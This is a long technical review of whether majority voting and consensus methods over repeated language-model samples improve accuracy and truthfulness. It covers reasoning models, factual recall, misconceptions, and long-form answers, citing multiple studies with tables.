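Developers can estimate in advance how much a vote might help. For yes-or-no decisions, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows how to calculate limits on the gain from voting, using just two responses to each of a set of questions with known answers. If the two responses are always both right or both wrong, voting has no randomness to average out. If often only one is right, voting could raise or lower accuracy a lot. In one experiment, a model that was less accurate on single calls overtook another after voting, so a ranking based on single calls may not hold with voting.

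### Can a gate decide when to vote?

If voting helps on some questions and harms on others, a program might learn when to use it. Researchers call such a program a gate. To be useful, a gate has to work without access to the right answers.

Bahuguna tested an agreement-based gate that drew eight samples and returned their most frequent answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise, it used a vote over 64 samples. Accuracy was 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, almost the same as always voting with 64 samples (0.369 and 0.313). The gate saved computation, using 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried was meaningfully more accurate than always voting.

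Bahuguna considers the failure of agreement unexplained, but the gate's design explains part of it. Both of the gate's options return the most frequent answer. If at least six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will nearly always choose the same answer, so the gate rarely changes the outcome. Avoiding the losses would require identifying the questions on which the most frequent answer is wrong and returning a different one. The example of the three questions shows why agreement may not be enough for this. It remains puzzling that strong agreement was such poor evidence of correctness for these models, and the section on confidence scores returns to this problem.

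A gate based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token, did no better. It averaged entropy over the whole output. In a later run with Qwen, outputs averaged about 602 tokens and only one of those was the answer, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested even smaller models, which people might run on a phone. They compared one greedy output with a vote of five, using Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. They ran each model at normal precision and compressed to 4 bits. The table shows how often the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer and how often it replaced a right one.

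| Model and problems | Greedy accuracy | Vote accuracy | Corrected | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 4-bit, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

Voting raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by 1.5 points, but it changed whether the answer was correct on 22.5% of the problems. A perfect gate for deciding when to vote would keep every correction and avoid every new error, so it would beat always voting by the share of problems on which voting turns a correct answer wrong. That share was between 3% and 10.5% in all eight combinations of model, precision and problem set.

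Voting lowered overall accuracy in only one combination, the 4-bit Qwen on MATH-500. There it corrected 8 wrong answers and replaced 14 correct ones with wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Five votes may have been too few for these models. In 80–90% of the cases where the vote replaced a right answer, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Yang and colleagues argue that more samples are not the obvious solution, because the right answer was often among the samples but lost the vote. But a right answer can lose a small vote by chance even when it is the model's most likely answer, and more samples would correct that. Yang and colleagues do expect the harm to shrink with more samples, but they tested only five. Chance is a much less likely explanation in the GPQA study, which used 64 samples per question.

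Their own gate used features such as problem length and the model's certainty in its greedy output. It skipped 45–99% of the votes and removed 36–79% of the computation. It kept an estimated 98% of the accuracy of always voting, but the intervals were wide, with lower ends between 76% and 86%. They also chose the gate's threshold on the same data they used to evaluate it. Like Bahuguna's agreement gate, the gate looks more useful for saving computation than for improving accuracy.

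### Weighting votes by confidence

Another approach keeps every vote but gives confident samples more weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, have the model assess its confidence in each line of reasoning, then return the answer with the highest total confidence. An adjustable temperature controls how much the confidence scores matter. At very high temperatures, the weights become equal and the method becomes an ordinary vote.

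One illustration of how weighted voting could reduce the number of samples uses a model that is right 60% of the time. An ordinary vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than ten are enough if right answers get twice the weight of wrong ones. The model's most likely answer is already right in this example, so weighting only reduces the number of samples needed to find it.

Correcting a wrong favourite is harder. With many samples, the average weight that an answer collects per sample approaches

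P(a | x) × the average confidence of samples that give answer a

If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and its most likely wrong answer with probability 0.4, the right answer wins a confidence-weighted vote only if its samples' average confidence score is more than twice that of the wrong answer's samples. The score therefore has to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A score that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones scales the weights of all the answers to a question by the same factor, so the result doesn't change.

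Bahuguna tested whether Qwen's confidence when it names an option differs between right and wrong samples, both across questions and within the same question. Across all questions, 82.0% of the right samples had very high confidence, compared with 76.2% of the wrong ones. Within the same question, Bahuguna detected no difference. Qwen was extremely confident even in samples that disagreed with the most frequent answer, with median odds of at least 780 million to one for its chosen option over the next best. Its earlier reasoning seems to have already determined the choice by the time it names an option, so confidence at that point can't show which line of reasoning was sound. Bahuguna didn't build a weighted vote from this score, and other confidence scores may work better.

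Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven weighting methods on eight open models and five benchmarks. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an ordinary vote. The weighted and ordinary votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so weighting could have raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points. When the two disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting may therefore help slightly, but probably not enough to justify relying on it.

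Some of the scores were also unreliable across settings. In Qwen3-8B, a final answer with a high probability was more likely to be right when the model answered without extended reasoning, but more likely to be wrong when it reasoned first. A weight tuned in one setting could therefore favour errors in the other.

### What is left for voting in reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering get most questions in the standard tests right, so voting has less to improve. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which cost about 15 times as much as a single sample. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 samples improved accuracy by only 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

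*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports how voting over five samples changed models' answers to 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made none wrong. For DeepSeek-R1, it corrected nine and made two wrong. When these leading models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option in all five samples, so voting could not change the answer. For a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, voting corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong, a net gain of 3.9 points, which was larger than that of any leading model.

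These comparisons can't show whether reasoning itself changes how voting works, since the models also differ in size and training. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without extended reasoning using the same weights. Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, taking eight samples for each of 1,171 questions.

Reasoning made the model's wrong answers more alike. The probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger version on MATH-500. The increase remained when Althoubi looked only at questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it wasn't just because reasoning had removed the easier questions. Concentrated errors make voting less accurate, because a right answer with a probability of 0.3 wins when the wrong answers are widely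 scattered but loses to a single wrong answer with a probability of 0.4.

At the same time, reasoning made the model right more often. The average share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in both the reasoning models and the others. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 points, against 3.5 for the others, because they had fewer errors to remove. So a small gain on an easy benchmark doesn't mean that voting has stopped working, since harder problems leave more room for improvement.

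Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition maths problems that are still hard for them. A majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time, so even a perfect way of choosing among the samples would have added only 9.3 percentage points. When the vote was wrong, none of the samples was right more than half the time.

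They then tried to correct the vote with eight more attempts, replacing the voted answer only if enough of the attempts agreed on a different one. When the same model simply reasoned again, the result hardly ever changed, as expected from the convergence argument, because the new samples came from the same answer distribution. Having the model write programs to compute the answer worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong, although so few answers changed that the true rate of such errors might not be zero.

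Attempts by a more accurate model corrected up to 9 answers per 100, but they didn't make the weaker model's vote worth keeping. A vote among 16 samples from DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter model was right on 69.6% of the problems. Replacing its answer with Qwen3-30B's when at least five of eight Qwen3-30B attempts agreed raised accuracy by 14 points. But a vote among those eight attempts alone was right on 84.0%, which is at least as good as the combination and doesn't require the weaker model's 16 samples.

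## Does voting make factual answers more truthful?

Most of the evidence for voting comes from mathematics and science problems, where a model must work out the answer. Many factual questions need only recall. A model either learned the name of a book's author in training or it didn't, and reasoning for longer won't supply the name. Voting helps less with these questions, mainly because recall errors and calculation errors tend to spread differently across samples.

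### Slips scatter, false beliefs repeat

Suppose a calculation has six steps, with a 15% chance of a slip at each. The model gets through all six correctly in about 38% of its samples (0.85⁶). If a slip at any step is equally likely to produce any of five different wrong results, each wrong answer that comes from a single slip has a probability of only about 1.3%. The right answer wins the vote easily, even though most samples are wrong.

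Voting can make answers less truthful when a model has learned a common false belief. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) gives the example of asking which forbidden fruit Adam and Eve ate. The Bible doesn't specify the fruit, but a model may answer that it was an apple because people so often write this. Every sample draws on the same learned association. If "an apple" has a probability of 0.7, a single sample has up to a 30% chance of being right, but a majority vote over many samples will almost always be wrong.

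*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows that the accuracy of voting depends heavily on whether the wrong responses agree with each other. In one example, a question has 20 stored responses, 8 right and 12 wrong, so a single response drawn at random is right 40% of the time. A vote among nine responses drawn at random is right 20.5% of the time if the wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

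The distinction between recall and calculation isn't sharp. When a model has never learned an obscure fact, its guesses scatter, as DeepSeek-V3's guesses at a birthday did, but the right answer is no more common than the wrong ones. A model can also get a calculation wrong in the same way every time, for example by misreading the problem. Voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science questions that Bahuguna tested, although many of them require reasoning.

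Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and looked at the problems on which the most frequent answer was wrong. That answer made up 65–87% of the wrong responses, depending on the model. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, the figure was 20–63%. Selecting problems this way guarantees some concentration, because a wrong answer can only outnumber the right one if enough samples repeat it.

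### Which errors does training filter out?

Training data contain contradictions, so it isn't obvious why a model should be more likely to produce true statements than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one training set, while in another a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type.

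Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0% when the errors were random but only 48.8% when they followed one rule. The second figure was slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter. Models with up to three billion parameters showed the same contrast.

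Models also did not favor true statements over consistent falsehoods in ordinary text. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs both in their original form and with names swapped consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models preferred the original in slightly under half of the comparisons.

The preference for truth over random errors looks stronger if the correct solution is compared only with the one wrong solution in the training data, which raises the correct solution's share from 59.0% to 77.6%. Krestnikov treats this as a distortion, because the model spreads its remaining probability over many wrong solutions and the comparison counts just one of them. But this spreading helps voting. When each problem came with one correct solution and four different random errors, the correct solution had 36.1% of the probability and the four errors had at most 16% each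 on average. A vote would therefore often recover the truth from training data that contradicted it four to one.

A single false rule does not help in this way. The models preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, and in 90% of pairs when the ratio was 80 to 20.

These are tiny models trained mostly on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. One false rule of a different design also lost some probability to the truth, for reasons that remain unclear. Still, the experiments suggest that popular misconceptions may persist because they are wrong in the same way wherever they appear.

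### A test on yes-or-no questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues set out to test voting where no program can check the answer. They used five open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, and four sets of yes-or-no or true-or-false questions:

- BoolQ, with 100 questions of fact
- Com2Sense, with 100 short scenarios that either make sense or don't
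- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions, 35 of which suited the format
- Predict-the-Future, with 100 questions about events that took place after the models' training data ended

They drew 25 samples per question from each model, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, and also pooled the samples from all five models into a crowd of 125 votes. Besides majority voting, they tried returning the answer with the highest stated confidence, weighting votes by stated confidence, weighting votes by how popular the model expected the answer to be, and applying the "surprisingly popular" rule, which compares actual votes with predicted ones. The table averages their results for individual models at a temperature of 1.

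| Accuracy (%) | One sample | Majority | Highest confidence | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by predicted popularity | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 72.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| HLE | 19.7 | 18.9 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| Predict-the-Future | 50.7 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 49.1 | 50.5 |
| Com2Sense (four models) | 63.7 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 46.1 | 44.2 | 49.7 |

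No rule consistently beat a single sample, even when the models were pooled. On the forecasts, every rule did about as well as tossing a coin.

Stated confidence helped little because it rose faster than accuracy. On the HLE questions, picking the most confident sample was worse than picking one at random. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at predicting whether their own answers were right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that these signals mostly measure expected agreement.

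### The surprisingly popular rule

Drazen Prelec and two colleagues proposed a rule in 2017 for crowds in which the majority is wrong. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule returns the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but suppose that 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of the crowd to say the same. The other 20% know the right answer. They also know that Philadelphia is more famous, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

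0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92

People predicted that 92% would vote yes and 8% would vote no, but the actual split was 80% to 20%. The rule therefore returns no, which is correct.

The rule works because an informed minority expects to lose the vote. Samples from a single model are unlikely to include such a minority, since they all come from the same weights. Without one, the result depends on how accurately the model predicts its own vote share. If 24 of 25 samples (96%) are yes and the average prediction is 98%, the rule returns no, whether or not that is correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the gap between votes and predictions favoured the correct answer on some sets of questions and an incorrect one on others.

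Their most striking evidence, that reversing the rule's answers gave 80% accuracy on HLE, reflects the questions more than the rule. On a yes-or-no question, reversing any rule that is usually wrong gives one that is usually right. The individual models' majority votes were correct on only 9–29% of these questions, so reversing those would have given 71–91%. The team also writes in an appendix that the rule brought large gains on HLE, which conflicts with both the main text and the results for individual models.

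*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also found that the rule did no better than an ordinary majority among language models, but for a different reason. The majority was usually right in its tests, so the rule had few mistakes to correct. The paper estimated the expected votes from how the models' answers were related instead of asking the models for predictions.

A related method did better on questions about misconceptions. Goel scored each possible answer by dividing its probability after the question by its probability after a bare question mark. This is essentially the same correction that Holtzman and colleagues used for rare wordings.

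Suppose a model is asked which Dutch city is the seat of government. It might give Amsterdam a probability of 0.5 and The Hague 0.3, so Amsterdam would win a vote. If their probabilities without the question are 0.4 and 0.05, dividing by these gives Amsterdam a score of 1.25 and The Hague a score of 6. This method favours the answer whose probability the question raises by the largest factor, and it doesn't need an informed minority or a model that can predict votes.

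On TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target popular misconceptions, this method raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over standard ways of picking the most probable answer. Accuracy didn't improve in every category of question. Goel used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 without instruction tuning and had them choose from a list on which nearly half of the answers were correct. Some of the gain may also come from correcting for rare wordings rather than avoiding misconceptions. These results don't justify expecting the same improvement when a model has to produce the true answer itself.

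### Do samples and models err together?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting fails because the errors are correlated. When they raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, for example, the most frequent answer changed in only 2.9% of 1,575 combinations of model and question. The figure ranged from 0.4% for Gemma-3-4B to 6.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. They infer that extra samples vary the wording of an answer but not the hypothesis behind it.

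But a low figure is almost guaranteed if the model answers immediately, because temperature never affects which of two tokens is more probable. If yes has a probability of 0.7 and no has 0.3 at a temperature of 1, yes has about 0.77 at a temperature of 0.7. Apart from chance in close votes, the most common answer can change only if the model writes something else before it answers. The 2.9% confirms that raising the temperature won't change a false belief, but it doesn't measure how many false beliefs the models have.

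Their other test removes knowledge as a factor by giving the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice is correct, so unrelated models should agree only by chance. Some pairs agreed more than that, with a correlation of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both models choose each letter equally often, a correlation of 0.35 means that they match about 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

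This is good evidence that models agree partly because they react in similar ways to irrelevant features of a prompt, and not only because they share facts. It bears mostly on pooling different models, though, since samples from one model share all of its tendencies anyway. And 0.35 was the highest value for any pair, measured on a task unlike any real question. A more directly relevant finding is that when several models got the same MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

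### How far does the negative result reach?

Voting corrects errors mainly because wrong answers can scatter, which lets the right answer win without a majority. When the answer is a name or a number, it can win with 30% of the probability. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half. The experiment by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore leaves out this main benefit of voting. They describe yes-or-no questions as "the most favorable setting" for voting, but in this important respect such questions are the least favourable.

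The prompts also asked for just a yes or a no. Self-consistency was designed to combine different lines of reasoning, and a model that answers immediately produces none. If it gives one option a probability of 0.95, a majority vote over 25 samples will almost always return the same answer as a single sample.

The question sets are also small. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals for majority voting extend about nine points either way, and with the 35 from HLE they can extend about 14. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on BoolQ rose from 74.0% for a single sample to 79.9% for the majority, but the interval for the majority runs from 72% to 88%, so the gain could be luck. A test of this size would not reveal a typical benefit of two points. The results therefore show no consistent gain, but they don't rule out a small one.

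The selection of HLE questions also works against voting, because the benchmark includes only questions that leading models had already failed. Models that fail the same yes-or-no question must all have given the same wrong answer, so accuracy far below 50% on such a set is partly a result of how the questions were selected.

Voting appears to do a great deal of harm on Com2Sense, but this result is hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B was right in 62.5% of single samples but in only 38.9% of votes. For both figures to hold, an average of at least 39% of samples must have been right on the questions where the vote was wrong. The results of such close votes should tend to change from one run to the next, yet the winning answer changed for only 1.5% of the Com2Sense combinations when the temperature changed. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues don't explain the drop, so it is weak evidence that voting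 causes harm.

The forecasting result is easier to accept, but it is narrow. Single samples were right about half the time, so there was no knowledge for a vote to amplify. Forcing a yes or no answer also discards the difference between a 55% and a 95% chance. A 2026 workshop abstract listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) describes combining probability forecasts from several models and pushing the combined forecast further from 50%. Scoring a model against this combined forecast gave nearly the same estimate of its skill as scoring it against actual outcomes. Simple averages and medians could work poorly. So agreement between models can carry information about future events, at least when the models report probabilities and the method of combining them is good.

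The study's explanation for mathematics is its weakest point. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write that voting succeeds there because a verifier can filter out wrong answers. But voting raised PaLM's accuracy on grade-school problems without a verifier, using only a count of final answers. In the team's own MATH data, the most frequent answer was right on 74–96% of the problems, depending on the model, so agreement was a good guide to the truth. Without a verifier, the success of voting depends on whether the right answer is the one the model gives most often.

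The team has since softened its claim. Co-author Jessica Chudnovsky announced *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* as their ICML paper in July 2026, in a post that the news aggregator traeai (2026) reprinted. In the earlier abstract, the team asked whether extra sampling can make answers more truthful and concluded that "surprisingly, it cannot". The paper's lay summary states that polling "usually does not" make them more truthful, which fits the data better.

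### Voting on names, dates and trivia

Open-ended questions are a fairer test of voting because wrong answers can differ from one another, but the gains are still small. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions each, such as who a person's spouse was or which company made a product. On average, greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time, and the most frequent of 1,000 sampled answers was right 22.0% of the time. One model gained 1.6 points and another lost 0.1.

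On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, so no vote could have succeeded. On the rest, the vote was right about half the time. The models' internal activity did contain information about some of the missing answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge answers from this activity, then added the true answer to the candidates. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. When the classifier chose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to greedy decoding, about three times the relative gain from voting. Unlike a vote, the classifier needs training questions with known answers.

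In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew up to 1,024 samples per question on six benchmarks, using prompts that had the model write its own imaginary search results before answering. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one right answer for 81.2% of the questions, almost the same share as a model nearly nine times its size. With so many attempts, some of these must be lucky guesses. Majority voting improved accuracy only marginally.

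Fan and colleagues' other results support the distinction between recall and calculation. For the same number of tokens, reasoning at length before answering didn't improve Qwen3 models' results on these questions, though it does on difficult mathematics. Llama models also did better on these questions than Qwen models, which are usually stronger at mathematics. Fan and colleagues suggest that such questions depend more on stored knowledge than on thinking.

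*Latent Self-Consistency* allows a direct comparison, because it reports the same voting method on several benchmarks.

| Accuracy of the vote (%) | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.3 | 87.0 | 89.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 32.8 | 35.8 | 38.3 |
| TriviaQA | 70.9 | 72.9 | 73.1 |

In these figures, from *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025), voting accuracy was still rising at 20 samples on both mathematics benchmarks but had almost levelled off by ten on TriviaQA. TruthfulQA answers are full sentences, so exact-match voting doesn't work. The paper's own method, which picks the response most similar to the others, scored 44.5% with five samples and 43.6% with 20. The decline is too small to mean much, but the extra samples didn't help on these questions,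 which invite popular misconceptions.

Voting brings only small gains on trivia, probably in part because greedy decoding usually finds the model's most probable answer already, since a name has few phrasings and needs no long solution. Voting on trivia therefore mainly corrects for unlucky random samples, so its benefit is larger when measured against a single random sample than against greedy output.

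Voting can improve factual accuracy much more when the model looks things up. *Aviary* (2024) describes AI agents that use tools to answer multiple-choice questions about DNA sequences and about findings in scientific papers. Majority voting raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both sets. On the questions about papers, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89% with voting, compared with 67% for an earlier system. Part of the gain may come from excluding runs that failed or ended with the agent unsure, since these lower single-run accuracy but don't count in the vote. Separate runs can also search for different terms and read different passages, which would make them less likely to repeat one another's mistakes than samples that all rely on the model's memory.

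## Can consensus make long answers more factual?

Two biographies of the same person almost never match word for word, so a program can't count them as votes the way it counts names or numbers. It first needs a definition of agreement. Researchers have tried comparing whole responses, single sentences, the next word of an answer, and individual claims. The choice of what to compare affects how many errors a method removes and how much true detail it loses.

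### A vote over claims

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. *Beyond Precision* (2026) scores such answers on factual precision, the share of claims that evidence supports, and factual recall, how fully the answer covers the relevant facts. A method can raise precision just by shortening the answer. For example, a biography that gave only a person's name would have perfect precision but almost no recall.

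Suppose a model writes five short biographies of an invented chemist who taught at Utrecht.

| Claim | Samples that contain it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes |
| She taught at Leiden | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no |
| She was born in 1931 | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| She won a national prize | 1, 3, 4 | yes |
| A catalyst is named after her | 2, 5 | yes |
| She studied in Vienna | 5 | yes |
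| She was born in 1932 | 4 | no |
| She was born in 1929 | 5 | no |
| She wrote a novel | 1 | no |
| She died in Paris | 5 | no |

The average sample has 2.8 true claims and 1.6 false ones, a precision of 64%. Keeping only the claims that appear in at least three samples leaves three true claims and one false one, so precision rises to 75%. The vote removes the wrong birth years, the novel and the death in Paris because too few samples repeat each one. It also removes two true details, the catalyst and Vienna, and keeps the false claim about Leiden.

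A stricter threshold doesn't always improve precision. Requiring four samples leaves only "chemist" and "Leiden", for a precision of 50%, whereas requiring two brings back the catalyst and raises precision to 80%.

### Choosing one whole response

The simplest approach is to have the model itself judge which responses agree. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, sampled eight responses, put them all into one prompt, and asked the same model to select the most consistent. On TruthfulQA, this method raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7% for Google's PaLM 2-L, and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5. The answers were at least as informative as before, so the gains didn't come from evasive replies. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model, which matches human ratings about 90–95% of the time, judged truthfulness.

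More samples didn't always help, because the model has to read and compare all of them at once. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell when the number of responses went from eight to 16, and scores on summaries of television episodes stopped improving after five. Asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised the scores further. But those scores measure word overlap with a human-written summary, and an instruction to prefer detail doesn't guard against invented details.

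Weaker models may not compare the responses properly. In *Integrative Decoding*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that open models with seven to nine billion parameters tended to pick the first response in the prompt. Universal self-consistency lowered LLaMA-2-7B's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 50.7% to 46.3%. Chen and colleagues had shuffled the order five times and seen almost no change in PaLM 2-L's average scores. That test would miss much of the problem, however, because a model that always picks the first response would be picking at random after each shuffle, and its average score would stay the same.

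*Latent Self-Consistency* chooses a response by measuring how similar the responses are, instead of having the model judge them. The method adds six special tokens to the end of each response and averages the model's internal representations of them into one list of numbers, an embedding. Training adjusts only these tokens, so that responses with the same final answer get similar embeddings and responses with different answers get dissimilar ones. The method then returns the response whose embedding is most similar to the others, giving extra weight to close matches. This adds at most 0.9% to the running time, compared with 7–18% for universal self-consistency.

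It was much better than universal self-consistency at finding the consensus. With Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, it chose a response from the largest group of agreeing responses 93% of the time, against 81%. But the majority was often wrong, so this didn't make its answers more truthful. GPT-4.1 judged 43.5% of them true, against 44.2% for universal self-consistency and 39.9% for a single sample. With 817 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between the two consensus methods is too small to be meaningful.

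Sometimes the sampled answers are too similar for consensus to help much. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) grouped responses by meaning and returned one from the largest group. Going from one sample to 64 raised accuracy on mathematics from 64% to 74%, but raised a language model's scores for open-ended answers by only a fraction of a point. For a typical open-ended prompt, nearly all 64 answers fell into the same group. Such groups may be too coarse to catch factual errors, since two biographies can mean much the same thing overall but give different birth years.

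*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a comparison on competition mathematics. Choosing the response with the most typical embedding worked better as the number of samples grew. This method performed almost as well as an ordinary vote when the embedding covered only the final answer, but less well when it covered the entire solution, apparently because the rest of the text dilutes the influence of the final answer.

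### A similarity vote at Meta

MBR decoding also returns one whole response. In *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026) used a utility function that gives 60% of the weight to the similarity of two responses' embeddings and 40% to the words the responses share in the same order. They drew eight responses per question, four from Llama 3.3 70B and four from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

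| | Greedy decoding | Universal self-consistency | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 69.5% | 76.5% | 80.3% |
| LegalBench, interpreting clauses (balanced accuracy) | 34.0% | 36.5% | 50.2% |
| LegalBench, applying rules (F1) | 42.9% | 45.5% | 50.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 judged the TruthfulQA answers. Its verdicts matched human labels on 91 of 100 questions, and matched its own earlier verdicts 93.3% of the time. Fang and colleagues call the selection near-optimal because an "oracle" with access to the reference answers scored only 81.5%. But their oracle picked the response whose characters best matched the reference, and that response may not be true, so a better selector could score higher.

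The LegalBench results use exact measures and no model judge. But they provide little evidence about long answers, because at least some of the tasks ask for a single word, such as "Entailment" or "Yes", and similarity scoring on those tasks is close to an ordinary vote.

Meta also used the method to draft explanations of legal texts for its engineers. Four models each wrote four responses at different temperatures, and the system abstained if the best average similarity was below 0.8. Mixing models matters because responses from one model tend to share errors. If K models write M responses each, and responses from the same model have a correlation of ρ, the pool is worth only

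KM / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent responses. With four models, four responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the 16 responses are worth 6.4 independent ones. Unlimited responses from the same four models would be worth only eight. The formula optimistically treats different models as independent. The accompanying proof that consensus approaches the truth also assumes that false answers are scattered.

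Two legal experts compared the drafts without knowing where they came from, and Fang and colleagues counted only the cases on which both agreed. The experts preferred the drafts from MBR decoding to those from universal self-consistency in 17 cases and preferred the latter in 2. They also preferred the MBR drafts to texts that lawyers had written without AI, by 30 to 7.

This is better evidence of quality than of factual accuracy. The MBR drafts contradicted the source less often than the lawyers' texts (2.5% against 4.7%) but contained uncited references more often (25.2% against 12.4%). These were often numbers that the model had calculated from the source. The lawyers' biggest disadvantage was missing key sections (28.0% against 0.8%), partly because they defined each term once for the whole document while the experts saw isolated passages. Fang and colleagues didn't break down the errors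 of universal self-consistency, so we can't tell from the 17 wins whether the MBR drafts contained fewer false statements or were better written.

### Summaries that people checked

A summary is factual if the source document supports it, so people can check it without outside research. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) presents ConSUM, a method that combines two scores. The consensus score compares each of 16 candidate summaries with 64 other samples, using a metric that estimates whether one text follows from another. The consistency score compares the candidate with the article. Consensus has a 75% weight in the final score.

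Crowdworkers rated summaries of 50 news articles for factuality on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary decoding scored 4.79, consensus alone 4.74, and the two best versions of ConSUM 4.87 and 4.77. The version that scored 4.87 was also rated slightly more informative than ordinary decoding (4.30 against 4.19), so its higher factuality score didn't come from leaving things out. But with only 50 articles and ratings this close to the maximum, these differences are weak evidence of improvement.

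Automatic metrics gave a more mixed picture. FIZZ, a metric that splits a summary into small claims and checks each against the article, gave the following scores for news summaries by three older models:

| FIZZ score | Ordinary decoding | Consensus only | Article check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples as candidates | 39.4 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 52.4 |
| Beam search outputs as candidates | 68.4 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 65.9 |

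Consensus helped when the candidates were random samples but hurt when they came from a type of beam search, whose outputs were already more factual. Checking against the article alone scored highest in both cases, though the comparison somewhat favours this method because it used a metric that works much like FIZZ. Still, when a source document is available, agreement among summaries seems a poor substitute for checking them against it.

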